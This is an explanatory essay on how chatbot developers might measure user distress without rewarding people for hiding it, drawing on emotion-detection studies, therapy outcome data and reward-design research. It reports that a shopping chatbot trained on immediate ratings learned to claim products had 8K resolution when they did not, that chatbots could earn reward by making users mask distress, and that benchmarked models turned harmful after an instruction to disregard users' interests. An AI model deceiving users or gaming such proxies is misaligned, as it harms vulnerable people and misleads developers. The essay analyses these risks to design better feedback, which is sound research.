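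A SoftBank official told The Japan News that it is often difficult to separate harassment from legitimate complaints, and that removing only the upsetting element is effective. The advantage is that nobody has to decide during a call whether the complaint is legitimate. Guidelines from Aeon Kyushu (2025), a regional branch of the supermarket group, instead tell staff to listen first without assuming harassment, and to check the facts, including camera footage, before a store manager decides whether the demand was legitimate. This takes longer, but it gives the store a chance to find out that the customer was right.

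A company could soften the voice and still investigate the complaint, but it might feel less need to. Mynavi News notes that continued harassment can drive employees to quit, which is expensive. If double charges cause many of the angry calls, the cost of replacing agents gives the letting agency a reason to fix its billing. Once the calls become bearable, the agency has less reason to do so, and tenants may go on being charged twice. The problem would be worse if managers also judged customers' anger from the converted audio, because the number of angry calls would seem to fall even if nobody corrected the bills.

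## Reading distress from words and faces

If software could detect distress from people's messages and faces, a company wouldn't have to ask them how they feel. The software would detect a person's distress even if she wrote on a questionnaire that she was fine. This would work only if words and faces closely matched feelings, and if people kept expressing themselves the same way once they knew that software was monitoring them.

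### Facebook's experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 of its users saw. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between friends who can't see or hear each other. Facebook's News Feed already showed people only a selection of their friends' posts. The experimenters hid some positive posts from some users' feeds and some negative posts from others'. Each targeted post had a 10–90% chance of being hidden at any one viewing, depending on the user's ID number, but it stayed on the friend's own page. Comparison groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

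The experimenters classified posts with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which has lists of positive and negative words. A post counted as positive or negative if it contained even one word from the matching list. They then used the same lists to score the users' own posts that week. The table shows how each group differed from its comparison group, in percentage points.

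| Change to the feed | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.1 | +0.04 | 96.7% as many |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% as many |

These effects are tiny. About 620,000 of the users posted something, and they wrote about 197 words each on average. A fall of 0.07 percentage points is then

197 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.14 words,

or one negative word fewer for every seven people. Kramer and colleagues reply that the change to the feed was slight too, and that small effects add up across a network of Facebook's size.

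Kramer and colleagues conclude that friends' emotions influence people's own moods, but they didn't ask anyone about their mood. A woman whose feed turns more cheerful may cheer up, or she may feel that her bad news would look out of place and post a holiday photo instead. They argue that mimicry alone can't explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But someone who wants to fit in with cheerful company would use both fewer negative words and more positive ones.

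The way one counts also matters. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less, while negative words made up slightly more of what they wrote. If that share rose from 1.6%, the average in the study, to 1.64%, the number of negative words per person changed by a factor of

0.967 × 1.64 / 1.60 ≈ 0.99.

The number of negative words fell by about 1%, so a simple count would have shown less distress among people whose feeds had just become bleaker. Kramer and colleagues used percentages to avoid this problem.

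Critics also objected that Facebook had relied on its general terms of use for consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on this.

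### Word counts and people's own reports

*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared counts of emotional words in posts by 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users with how those users said they felt, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, the two measures share about 4% of their variance.

A system meant to relieve distress has to notice when the same person feels better or worse than before. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, tested whether word counts can do this in four studies of young adults who reported their feelings throughout the day. The participants' reported feelings did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, and those words did not predict their reported feelings. Simulations with many more observations did produce significant links, but half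 of them ran in the wrong direction, so more data would not necessarily make the method work.

Jessie Sun and colleagues found much the same for speech in *The Language of Well-Being* (2020). They had 185 students wear a recorder for a week and report their emotions four times a day. The recorder captured 30 seconds of sound every 9.5 minutes (Warren, 2019, *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier*). Across 1,579 comparisons, LIWC's emotion scores had no significant link with how the students said they felt. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting even a weak link (a standardised effect of 0.11 to 0.12), so it would probably have detected one strong enough to be useful.

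One problem with word lists is that they ignore context. Warren's example is "pretty", which LIWC counts as positive even in "it was pretty terrible".

People who read or listened to the same material did better. Judges' ratings of the Facebook posts consistently predicted how the writers felt. Listeners' ratings of the recordings also tracked changes in the students' reported emotions, with a standardised effect of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. When Sun and colleagues compared students with one another, the listeners couldn't reliably tell who felt worse on average. The recordings were short and many of the students were presumably having an ordinary week, but the results suggest that unhappiness is harder to hear than happiness.

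### Agreeing with readers and agreeing with the writer

Language models use context, so they may detect distress that word counts miss. But developers often test them against labels from outside readers. If a distressed woman writes "all good, just tired" to avoid a fuss, three readers and a model may all label her message neutral, and the model would get a perfect score on that message despite missing her distress.

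Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The study also used the F1 score, which rewards finding the writer's emotions and penalises wrong guesses. The models averaged 0.40, compared with 0.32 for human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for other human readers. The models also agreed with one another more than the human readers did, which a developer could easily mistake for accuracy.

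All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The task was easier in one respect than detecting hidden distress, because writers labelled the emotions they thought a post expressed, whether or not they had felt them. Some chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, found that readers often misjudge writers' actual states, and warn that models trained on labels based on these judgments may learn the same errors. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, report that widely used models still have difficulty predicting the emotions people disclose about themselves.

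Developers can avoid part of this problem by collecting the writer's own ratings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that used essays US service workers wrote over several years, along with each worker's own ratings of how pleasant and how activated they felt. A model trained on these ratings doesn't learn from a stranger's guess, though a worker can still give a false rating.

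### Estimating mood during a conversation

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a two-week test of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, as part of a companion called PAIR. In 1,093 sessions, 19 adults described an event and rated their feelings from 1 to 9 before seeing PAIR's estimate. They then had a short supportive conversation and rated their feelings again.

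PAIR was quite good at estimating how pleasant participants' feelings were at the start. Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with their own ratings, compared with 0.32 for a word list. PAIR was much worse at estimating arousal (how activated or calm they felt), with a correlation of 0.24. Some participants spoke instead of typing, but the model received only a transcript, so it couldn't use their tone of voice. Even so, participants gave PAIR an average of 5.6 out of 7 for understanding how they felt in the moment.

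The errors in arousal would matter if PAIR's estimates became a reward. Its first estimates were on average 0.13 points below people's own ratings. After the conversation they were 1.10 points below. PAIR therefore overestimated how much people had calmed down by about

1.10 − 0.13 = 0.97 points.

A system rewarded for calming people that graded itself this way would get credit for almost a full point that its users didn't report. The model had instructions not to assume that the conversation had helped, but it may have treated its own soothing replies as evidence that they worked. It slightly underestimated how pleasant people felt afterwards, so it didn't exaggerate every benefit. Becoming calmer is also not always an improvement, because low arousal can mean dejection.

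In another trial, text and self-report gave different answers about which system worked better. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, randomly assigned 45 students to practise mindfulness for 30 days with a web page, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot built around dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for handling strong emotions. For the two chatbots, a model estimated the probability that each message was negative, neutral or positive, and turned these into a score from 0 to 10:

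score = 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

A message that is probably negative, with a 30% chance of being neutral and 10% of being positive, scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

The score rose by 4.28 points with the specialised chatbot and 1.59 with the ordinary one, a difference of about one standard deviation. Students also chose an emoji for their mood before and after practice, and those changes did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 15 students in each group, the trial could have missed a real difference in mood. But the specialised chatbot also guided students through exercises in describing things without judging them, which could easily make their language more positive whatever they felt. Ye and colleagues say that the score measures language, not emotional state. A company that used it as a reward would have favoured the specialised chatbot, even though the students' own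 mood ratings did not clearly favour either one.

### Estimating depression

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, sooner than those who got better. The remaining scores therefore made the improvement look larger than it was. This is a good reason to estimate depression from conversations people are already having.

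Tieleman and colleagues trained a model to estimate users' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from their first week of conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The users had filled in the questionnaire before they started. Among 422 users not included in the training data, the model's estimates correlated at 0.67 with the actual scores and were off by 4 points on average. Given one user above the usual cut-off of 10 and one below, it would rank them correctly 88% of the time.

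It was least accurate for people at either end of the scale. Of 127 users with severe depression, it placed 51 in the severe range and 20 in the moderate range or lower. Its estimates also haven't yet been shown to change when the same person gets better or worse, which matters most for a reward. Clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points as meaningful, and the model's average error is nearly that large. All the researchers work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and own shares in it.

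Another language model compared 750 users' transcripts with their questionnaire answers and found direct contradictions in 10% of cases. Among users with the lowest scores, the rate was one third. Such a user might deny sleep problems on the form and then describe them to Ash. Some of these people may have been masking their distress, and others may have filled in the form carelessly. Users with such low scores were rare, so the one-third figure is probably based on fewer than 30 people.

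Here the model is partly detecting another kind of self-report. A user who tells Ash that she can't sleep and feels worthless has answered two of the PHQ-9's questions without seeing the form. Li, Hussain and colleagues examined this overlap in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) by giving 110 people two interviews, one that asked directly about symptoms of depression and one about their life history.

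Models given the symptom interview predicted its score almost perfectly, because the interview essentially contained the answers. They were less accurate when given the life-history interview. But estimates from each interview correlated at about 0.54 with a separate PHQ-9 questionnaire, so asking about symptoms gave no advantage on an independent measure. This is encouraging for detection, because people reveal something about depression even when nobody asks about it directly. However, the participants had no particular reason to hide depression from the interviewer, so the result doesn't show what a model could detect in someone trying to hide it.

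### What a face shows

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

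Suppose that 10% of the people in a room are angry, that 30% of the angry people scowl, and that 10% of the others scowl for some other reason. Out of 1,000 people, 30 are angry and scowling and 90 are scowling without being angry. Only

30 / (30 + 90) = 25%

of the scowls come from angry people, and software that counted scowls would miss 70 of the 100 angry ones. The 10% figures are invented, but the software would have both problems under many other assumptions.

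Researchers who think expressions carry more information replied that looking for one fixed face for each of six emotions tests too simple a theory. Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argue in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that people express more than twenty kinds of emotion, often blended together, and use their voice and posture as well as their face. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen and colleagues used software to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries. They found that certain expressions tended to accompany the same situations, such as weddings or fireworks, in different parts of the world.

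That is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that did measure feelings, and found that the intensity of the reported emotion correlated at about 0.30 with the intensity of the expected expression. That could help in research on large groups, but it is too low for judging whether one person is in distress. People in the film experiments on suppression also showed less disgust when the experimenter asked them to.

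### The European ban

The European Union cited this weak scientific basis when it restricted emotion recognition. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The EU also cited the imbalance of power in those settings, where an employee or pupil can't easily refuse.

The Act makes an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly and says employers can't use it for general monitoring of staff for stress, burnout or depression. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects a tired pilot or driver.

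According to the guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types, and not from the content of a written message. It also protects workers and students but not customers, so a call centre may track its callers' emotions by voice but not its agents'. For both reasons, the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that estimates its users' distress from their messages, although other rules may apply.

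### What people hide when someone is reading

Even an accurate detector can detect only the distress that people still express. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they mentioned only mild thoughts. Shame was a less common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced the threat of hospitalisation.

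All 66 had concealed something, so the study can't show how common concealment is. Patients' records suggest that a denial is weak reassurance even in hospital. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or shortly after leaving. Where staff had recorded the patient's last answer about suicidal thoughts, 78% had denied having any. Some may have been telling the truth, since such thoughts can return quickly.

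Automatic monitoring may have a similar effect, but the evidence is less direct. In 2021, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed students about software that tracks what they do on school devices and accounts. 58% agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of the monitoring, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. The answers are self-reported, and the questions weren't specifically about distress.

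Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) looked at behaviour instead. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of the US government's online surveillance. Reading about terrorism is very different from confiding in someone, but the drop suggests that people can change what they do online even if no one has punished them.

People can also be franker with a machine, as they were with the animated interviewer they believed was automated. Their candour may depend on what they expect to happen next, since a conversation with software can feel private until it leads to a call to their parents or employer. Some loss of candour may be worth accepting if detection gets help to people in danger. But nobody can measure that loss from the messages alone, because they don't include what people have stopped writing.

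### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

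OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to count because they are rare. If 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users would flag about 1,485 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. About 40% of the flagged users would be false alarms, so a small improvement in the detector could make the count fall even if the users hadn't changed.

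Suppose, though, that the detector makes no mistakes and the count falls from 0.15% to 0.10% over a year. The table shows two ways this could happen, with invented figures for the number of users in distress and the share of them who express it.

| | Users affected | Share who say so | Users counted | Share of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 million | 60% | 1.2 million | 0.15% |
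| Fewer people suffer | 1.33 million | 60% | 0.8 million | 0.10% |
| Fewer people say so | 2 million | 40% | 0.8 million | 0.10% |

In the second row, 670,000 people are no longer in danger. In the third, nobody is safer, and 400,000 people have stopped saying how they feel. The count is the same in both rows, so OpenAI couldn't use it to tell whether a new version of ChatGPT had helped users or discouraged them from sharing their feelings.

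The third row could result from a well-meant change. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm seemed imminent, the authorities. This could save lives, but a teenager who fears her parents' reaction might stop mentioning such thoughts to ChatGPT, which would then have no reason to direct her to a crisis line.

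## Feedback that does not reward hidden distress

OpenAI's weekly count of users in distress can fall because fewer people suffer or because fewer say so. To tell these apart, a developer needs feedback that doesn't improve just because people stop expressing distress. Researchers have proposed several kinds and tested some of them, though often in other fields, and most prevent one failure but allow another.

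### Scoring the outcome later

If a developer scores a conversation days or weeks afterwards, the system gets no reward for relief that has worn off by then. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on shopping assistants in *RLHS*. People who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In the *RLHS* method, raters see the outcome before they give a rating.

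In their simulated shop, the chatbot usually had access to information about the products' features and the customer didn't. A language model played the customer, chose what to buy and rated the chatbot, either immediately or after a simulation had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. The researchers also calculated how well each purchase actually served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been suitable scored 0.8.

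Training on immediate ratings pushed the ratings up while the purchase score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't. Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
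| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The hindsight training also used simulated outcomes, so nobody had to wait for real ones or suffer from bad advice. But it is easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how a woman in arrears will feel next week. For that, a model has to know how people react to help, which is also where simulated users are weak. The shoppers also had no reason to hide their disappointment.

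A trial by the UK AI Security Institute measured people's wellbeing immediately after they talked to an AI and again two to three weeks later (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 UK adults in the trial talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the comparison group on a combined measure of wellbeing (−0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02, −0.07 to 0.04).

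A developer who scored these conversations immediately would have penalised the chatbot for discussing people's problems. Scoring them later would have removed that penalty but added no reward, because the advice left people no better off than a chat about hobbies did.

Delaying the reward makes training slower and harder. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a working system that trains models to forecast events, waits until the outcome should be known, looks it up and then assigns the reward. This is harder to do for distress, because there is no public record of how a user felt later, and a user may feel better for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

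Lasting improvements may also be rare. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), a study of simulated businesses, notes that when successes are rare, a small group of attempts may contain none, which leaves no successes to compare with the failures. If 5% of conversations succeed and training compares them in groups of eight, about 66% of the groups (0.95⁸) contain no success.

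*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests easier substitutes for follow-ups. A developer could score each reply on behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, or train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Both methods still rely on a proxy, so the developer would need real follow-ups to check them.

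If a system can predict the survey date, it can also game the survey by soothing people only just before then. Choosing the date at random and withholding it from the system makes this much harder.

### Collecting reports outside the conversation

Delayed feedback prevents masking only if someone other than the chatbot asks for it and the user believes the chatbot won't see her answer. *Improving access to psychological therapy* describes the opposite arrangement at a Doncaster pilot site for England's therapy service, where case managers read out the symptom questionnaires at the start of each telephone session and typed in the answers. A patient who wasn't improving had to tell the person trying to help him.

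Randomly asking some users in the chat and others on a private form, as a developer could do to test a therapy chatbot, can also help in choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose higher scores mean more distress, and users of both versions average 12 on the private form. In the chat, users of version A average 11.5 and users of version B average 9. Someone who saw only the chat scores would release version B, although its users feel no better and hide 3 points instead of 0.5. If scores have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error with 1,000 people in each group is

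5 × √(2/1000) ≈ 0.22 points,

so a difference of this size would be obvious.

Anonymity affected the reporting of PTSD among British troops in Iraq, and *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* reports that the anonymous group was also more likely to agree that they would "be seen as weak" (46.6%, against 34.2%). People who hide distress may therefore also hide their reasons for doing so.

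Private reports can still be wrong, and a developer could sometimes check them against other records. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* compared US service members' official pre-deployment forms with their medical records. Of those with a recent mental health diagnosis, only 48.2% said they had sought care in the past year. But medical records leave out anyone who never saw a doctor.

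Training a system to reduce the difference between the distress users report on a private form and in chat would be risky. The system could do this by earning users' trust, but also by making them ashamed enough to understate their distress on the private form too.

### People who don't answer

Separate questionnaires are easy to ignore. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 600 improve by 1 point and 400 get worse by 2. The true average change is

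(600 × 1 − 400 × 2) / 1000 = −0.2.

If 20% of those who improved answer the follow-up but only 5% of those who got worse, the developer receives 120 answers from the first group and 20 from the second. The measured average is

(120 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 140 ≈ +0.57.

The chatbot appears to help although it does harm on average. Counting the 860 missing people as unchanged gives 80/1000 = +0.08, which still has the wrong sign. If the last 20 dissatisfied people stopped answering too, the measured average would rise to +1. A system scored this way gets a higher score by driving away the users it has failed.

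Statisticians often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer. This works if the developer knows something that predicts who won't answer, such as how many sessions each user completed, and if those who answer and those who don't are otherwise alike. It fails if two users look identical in the records and one stays silent because she feels worse.

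A better remedy is to pick some of the 860 at random and persist until they answer. In this example 480 of them improved and 380 got worse, an average of about −0.33. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives

0.14 × 0.57 + 0.86 × (−0.33) ≈ −0.2,

which is the true figure. Persistence costs money, though, and the calculation is reliable only if nearly everyone in the random sample answers.

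The pattern occurs in real services. *A service evaluation of PTSD Resolution therapy for military veterans* reports that 39% of those below the clinical threshold for anxiety at the end of therapy answered a later follow-up, compared with 18% of those still above it. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, people who completed little of an online treatment were much more likely to skip the final questionnaire. Low completion also reduced improvement in depression by up to 41%.

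In Doncaster, researchers contacted 893 former patients an average of 42 weeks after treatment, first by post and then by phone, and 51% answered. Their recovery rate had fallen from 56% at the end of treatment to 50%. Those who answered had finished treatment with lower depression scores than patients in general, so the true rate was probably below 50%.

Missing responses can also make outcomes look worse than they are. *Using flawed, uncertain, proximate and sparse (FUPS) data*, a paper on child mental health services, points out that children who improve quickly may stop coming and never fill in a second questionnaire. A developer therefore can't assume that the true average is worse than the measured one.

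Asking at every session, as England's therapy service does, avoids most of these gaps. Doncaster had final scores for only 6% of patients on a questionnaire that it didn't give each time. However, case managers asked the questions, so the service got more answers but less independent ones. A private form at the end of every chat could make the answers both regular and independent. Paying people also helps. Luettgau and colleagues recruited participants through a platform that pays people to take part in research, and kept about 95% of them.

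### Goals and changes in a person's life

Before the first conversation, a developer could also ask users what they want, and later check whether they got it. The woman in arrears might write that she wants a payment plan by the end of the month. If the chatbot leaves her calm but without a plan, it has failed by her own standard. The shopping experiment used a simple version of this, since participants received their requirement before they started using the chatbot.

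Goals can change for good reasons. Someone who wants to win back a former partner may be better off giving up, and a chatbot judged by his original goal would have an incentive to keep him trying. But a chatbot that can revise a user's goal can also talk the user into an easier one, much as the booking models talked users out of their trips. Users could change their goals on a separate form, and the developer could report abandoned goals as their own category instead of counting them as successes.

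Achieving some goals produces evidence outside the conversation, such as a signed payment plan or a new job. This evidence is harder to fake than a mood rating but also harder to collect. Doncaster had employment data from before and after treatment for only 27% of patients. Among the 343 who answered the later survey's employment question, the number working and not on sick pay had risen from 155 to 190 (10 percentage points). There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have returned to work without treatment.

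Someone's life can change without her feeling better. She can return to work too early, for example, and be miserable there. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 75% of people given personal advice said they had followed it, yet they ended up no better off than people who had discussed hobbies. Evidence of such changes would also favour users whose problems have a practical solution over someone like a grieving man, who has no document that would show he is coping better.

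### Clinicians' criteria for a good conversation

All of these measures need something from the user. Clinicians can instead judge what the chatbot does. *MindEval* (2025) gives its lowest score for validation to a chatbot that "over-validates without therapeutic direction" or reinforces beliefs that keep someone unwell. Its highest score requires a balance between validation and progress. *VERA-MH* (2026) assesses whether a chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, is supportive and stays within the limits of AI.

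Such criteria do not directly reward a chatbot when a user seems calmer. They could still do so indirectly in real conversations, because a chatbot cannot be marked down for mishandling suicidal thoughts that the user never mentions. Tests with simulated users avoid this problem if those users disclose the same things to every chatbot.

Experts don't fully agree on what good conduct is. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians independently decided whether each criterion applied to a conversation and whether the chatbot had met it. At least two of the three gave the same answer in 612 of 658 cases. But agreement among all three was only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they disagreed about when a criterion applied.

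MIT Media Lab's recent *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests of ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations they often encouraged healthy coping but avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. The simulated conversations deliberately pressured the models, so these figures don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

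Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did less well with eating disorders, which a user may present as discipline or fitness. This matters for masking because someone who hides her distress is likely to show only subtle signs.

HumaneBench, another wellbeing benchmark, tested 15 models that behaved acceptably by default. According to the news site ForkLog, 67% of them began acting harmfully after a simple instruction to disregard people's interests.

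A model trained on a checklist might learn to recite the approved question about suicide and add a crisis line, which some users already take as rejection. The criteria also don't measure relief. *VERA-MH* covers a chatbot's safety but not its effectiveness, and MIT Media Lab acknowledges that passing a test of support for users' autonomy doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous.

### When a user reveals more distress

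Rewarding a chatbot for reducing expressed distress penalises it when a user comes to trust it and admits how bad she feels. The developer could ignore increases and reward only decreases, but the chatbot could then earn rewards by repeatedly upsetting a user and calming her down.

It is safer to attach no reward or penalty to what users tell the chatbot about their distress, but then nothing in the conversation penalizes a chatbot that actually makes someone feel worse. Only a measure taken outside the conversation can detect that harm.

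Rewarding disclosure would go too far in the other direction. *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a survey chatbot that scores answers on length, specificity, self-disclosure and emotion, then chooses the kinds of follow-up question predicted to raise the score. That makes sense for a survey, which is meant to collect detailed answers. A support chatbot with the same reward would score highest when people described their pain at length. It might encourage something like co-rumination, which was associated with closer friendships but also with more depression among girls.

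### Monitoring without training

A company can collect distress data to check for problems without using it in training. The system then gets no reward for changing what people report, so their reports are more likely to stay informative. A developer can remove the reward and still ask about distress, whereas Medicare stopped paying hospitals based on their pain scores and later stopped asking about pain at all.

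Some researchers want to train models on more of what users say. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training models on real conversations and the feedback users give during them. It reports clear improvements over other methods and describes a future in which models keep learning from their users after release. If a user tells such a model to stop suggesting she see a doctor, it may learn to stop even if she needs one.

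Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that developers should track how users change over time and use this information to align models. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first, then for training once the follow-ups have been validated. This order is sensible, but Goodhart's law still applies once training starts, so a developer who trains on some follow-ups needs to keep at least one measure out of training.

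Keeping data out of training means that if users are getting worse, staff have to work out why and fix the problem themselves, whereas training might have found a remedy automatically.

Staff can also reintroduce the pressure to hide distress if they routinely release whichever version of a chatbot has the lowest reported distress, because they will tend to choose versions whose users hide the most. It would be safer to use the measure only as an alarm that can stop a release, and to let outsiders collect it. The company would need to commit to this beforehand, since it could otherwise find reasons to ignore the alarm.

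### What the proposals do to the three actions

The woman in arrears had a distress level of 8 out of 10, and the chatbot could help with her bills, reassure her or signal that her distress was unwelcome. The table applies the proposals to the same invented numbers. The first four rows show rewards, and the last shows how much more distress she reports privately than to the chatbot.

| Proposal | Help | Reassurance | Signal that distress is unwelcome |
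|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the chat, a week later | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| Ask privately, at the end of the session | −0.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Ask privately, a week later | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask in the chat at the end, ignoring increases | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Payment plan in place after a week | Yes | No | No |
| Private report minus chat report, a week later | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Delaying the feedback still favours masking if that is the only change, and only making it private favours reassurance. Help ranks first only when the developer does both, or when the ranking is based on the woman's own goal. Ignoring increases in expressed distress removes the chatbot's penalty for helping but doesn't change the ranking. Clinicians would probably prefer help too, though they might not notice a slightly cool reply.

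### Privacy

Following someone for weeks requires linking their answers, which makes the answers less private. The British military researchers faced this tradeoff, because they could have followed the same people over time only by using identifiable forms. Promising confidentiality doesn't remove the problem. *The impact of the military mission in Afghanistan on mental health* concludes that Canadian screening, which was confidential but not anonymous, almost certainly underestimated how common mental health problems were.

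A developer can compare two versions of a chatbot without knowing respondents' names, as long as it knows which version each person used. For follow-ups, an outside organisation could hold the list that connects people to their answers. Evidence of a payment plan or a job is more intrusive because it reveals details the user may never have told the chatbot.

Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement can invite surveillance, and they propose that companies collect as little data as possible and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks. That is a good reason to measure something better than engagement, but it doesn't justify every kind of data collection. Opting in also worsens the problem of missing answers, since people who agree to follow-ups may differ from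 those who refuse.

### Is it paternalistic?

If a user says that a chatbot helps her, a developer who marks the conversation as a failure seems to be dismissing her judgment of her own experience. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% said AI had a positive influence on their lives overall, and about 4% said it had a negative one. People may also want comfort for its own sake, and it can make them less lonely even when it doesn't help them recover.

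Most of the proposals, however, rely on what users say about themselves. A private form, a later report and a goal set in advance all give the user's own view, either with less pressure or with more information. The shoppers lowered their rating of a chatbot from 3.74 to 2.65 after learning what they had bought, so a developer who used the second rating would be respecting their judgement. A developer who trains on immediate ratings is also choosing which of a user's statements count.

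This defence is weaker when someone's earlier and later views differ because of what he values. A man may prefer an hour of relief tonight even though he knows he will regret it tomorrow, and it isn't obvious that his later view should take priority. Anderson and colleagues would let him decide. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing, in which users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The chatbot would explain its disagreements briefly, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people.

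Clinicians' criteria are the easiest to criticize as paternalistic, because they judge patients' conversations by someone else's idea of a good one. Patients can help write the criteria. The panel that guided *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, included people who had received support from human therapists and from AI.

A company might also use evidence of masking against individual users. Random comparisons show how much people hide on average, but they can't show whether a particular woman is hiding anything when she says she is fine. If the chatbot told her she was hiding distress, it would often be wrong and would give her a reason to tell it less. The developer can use the average to judge the chatbot, while the chatbot takes her answer seriously and leaves her free to say more.
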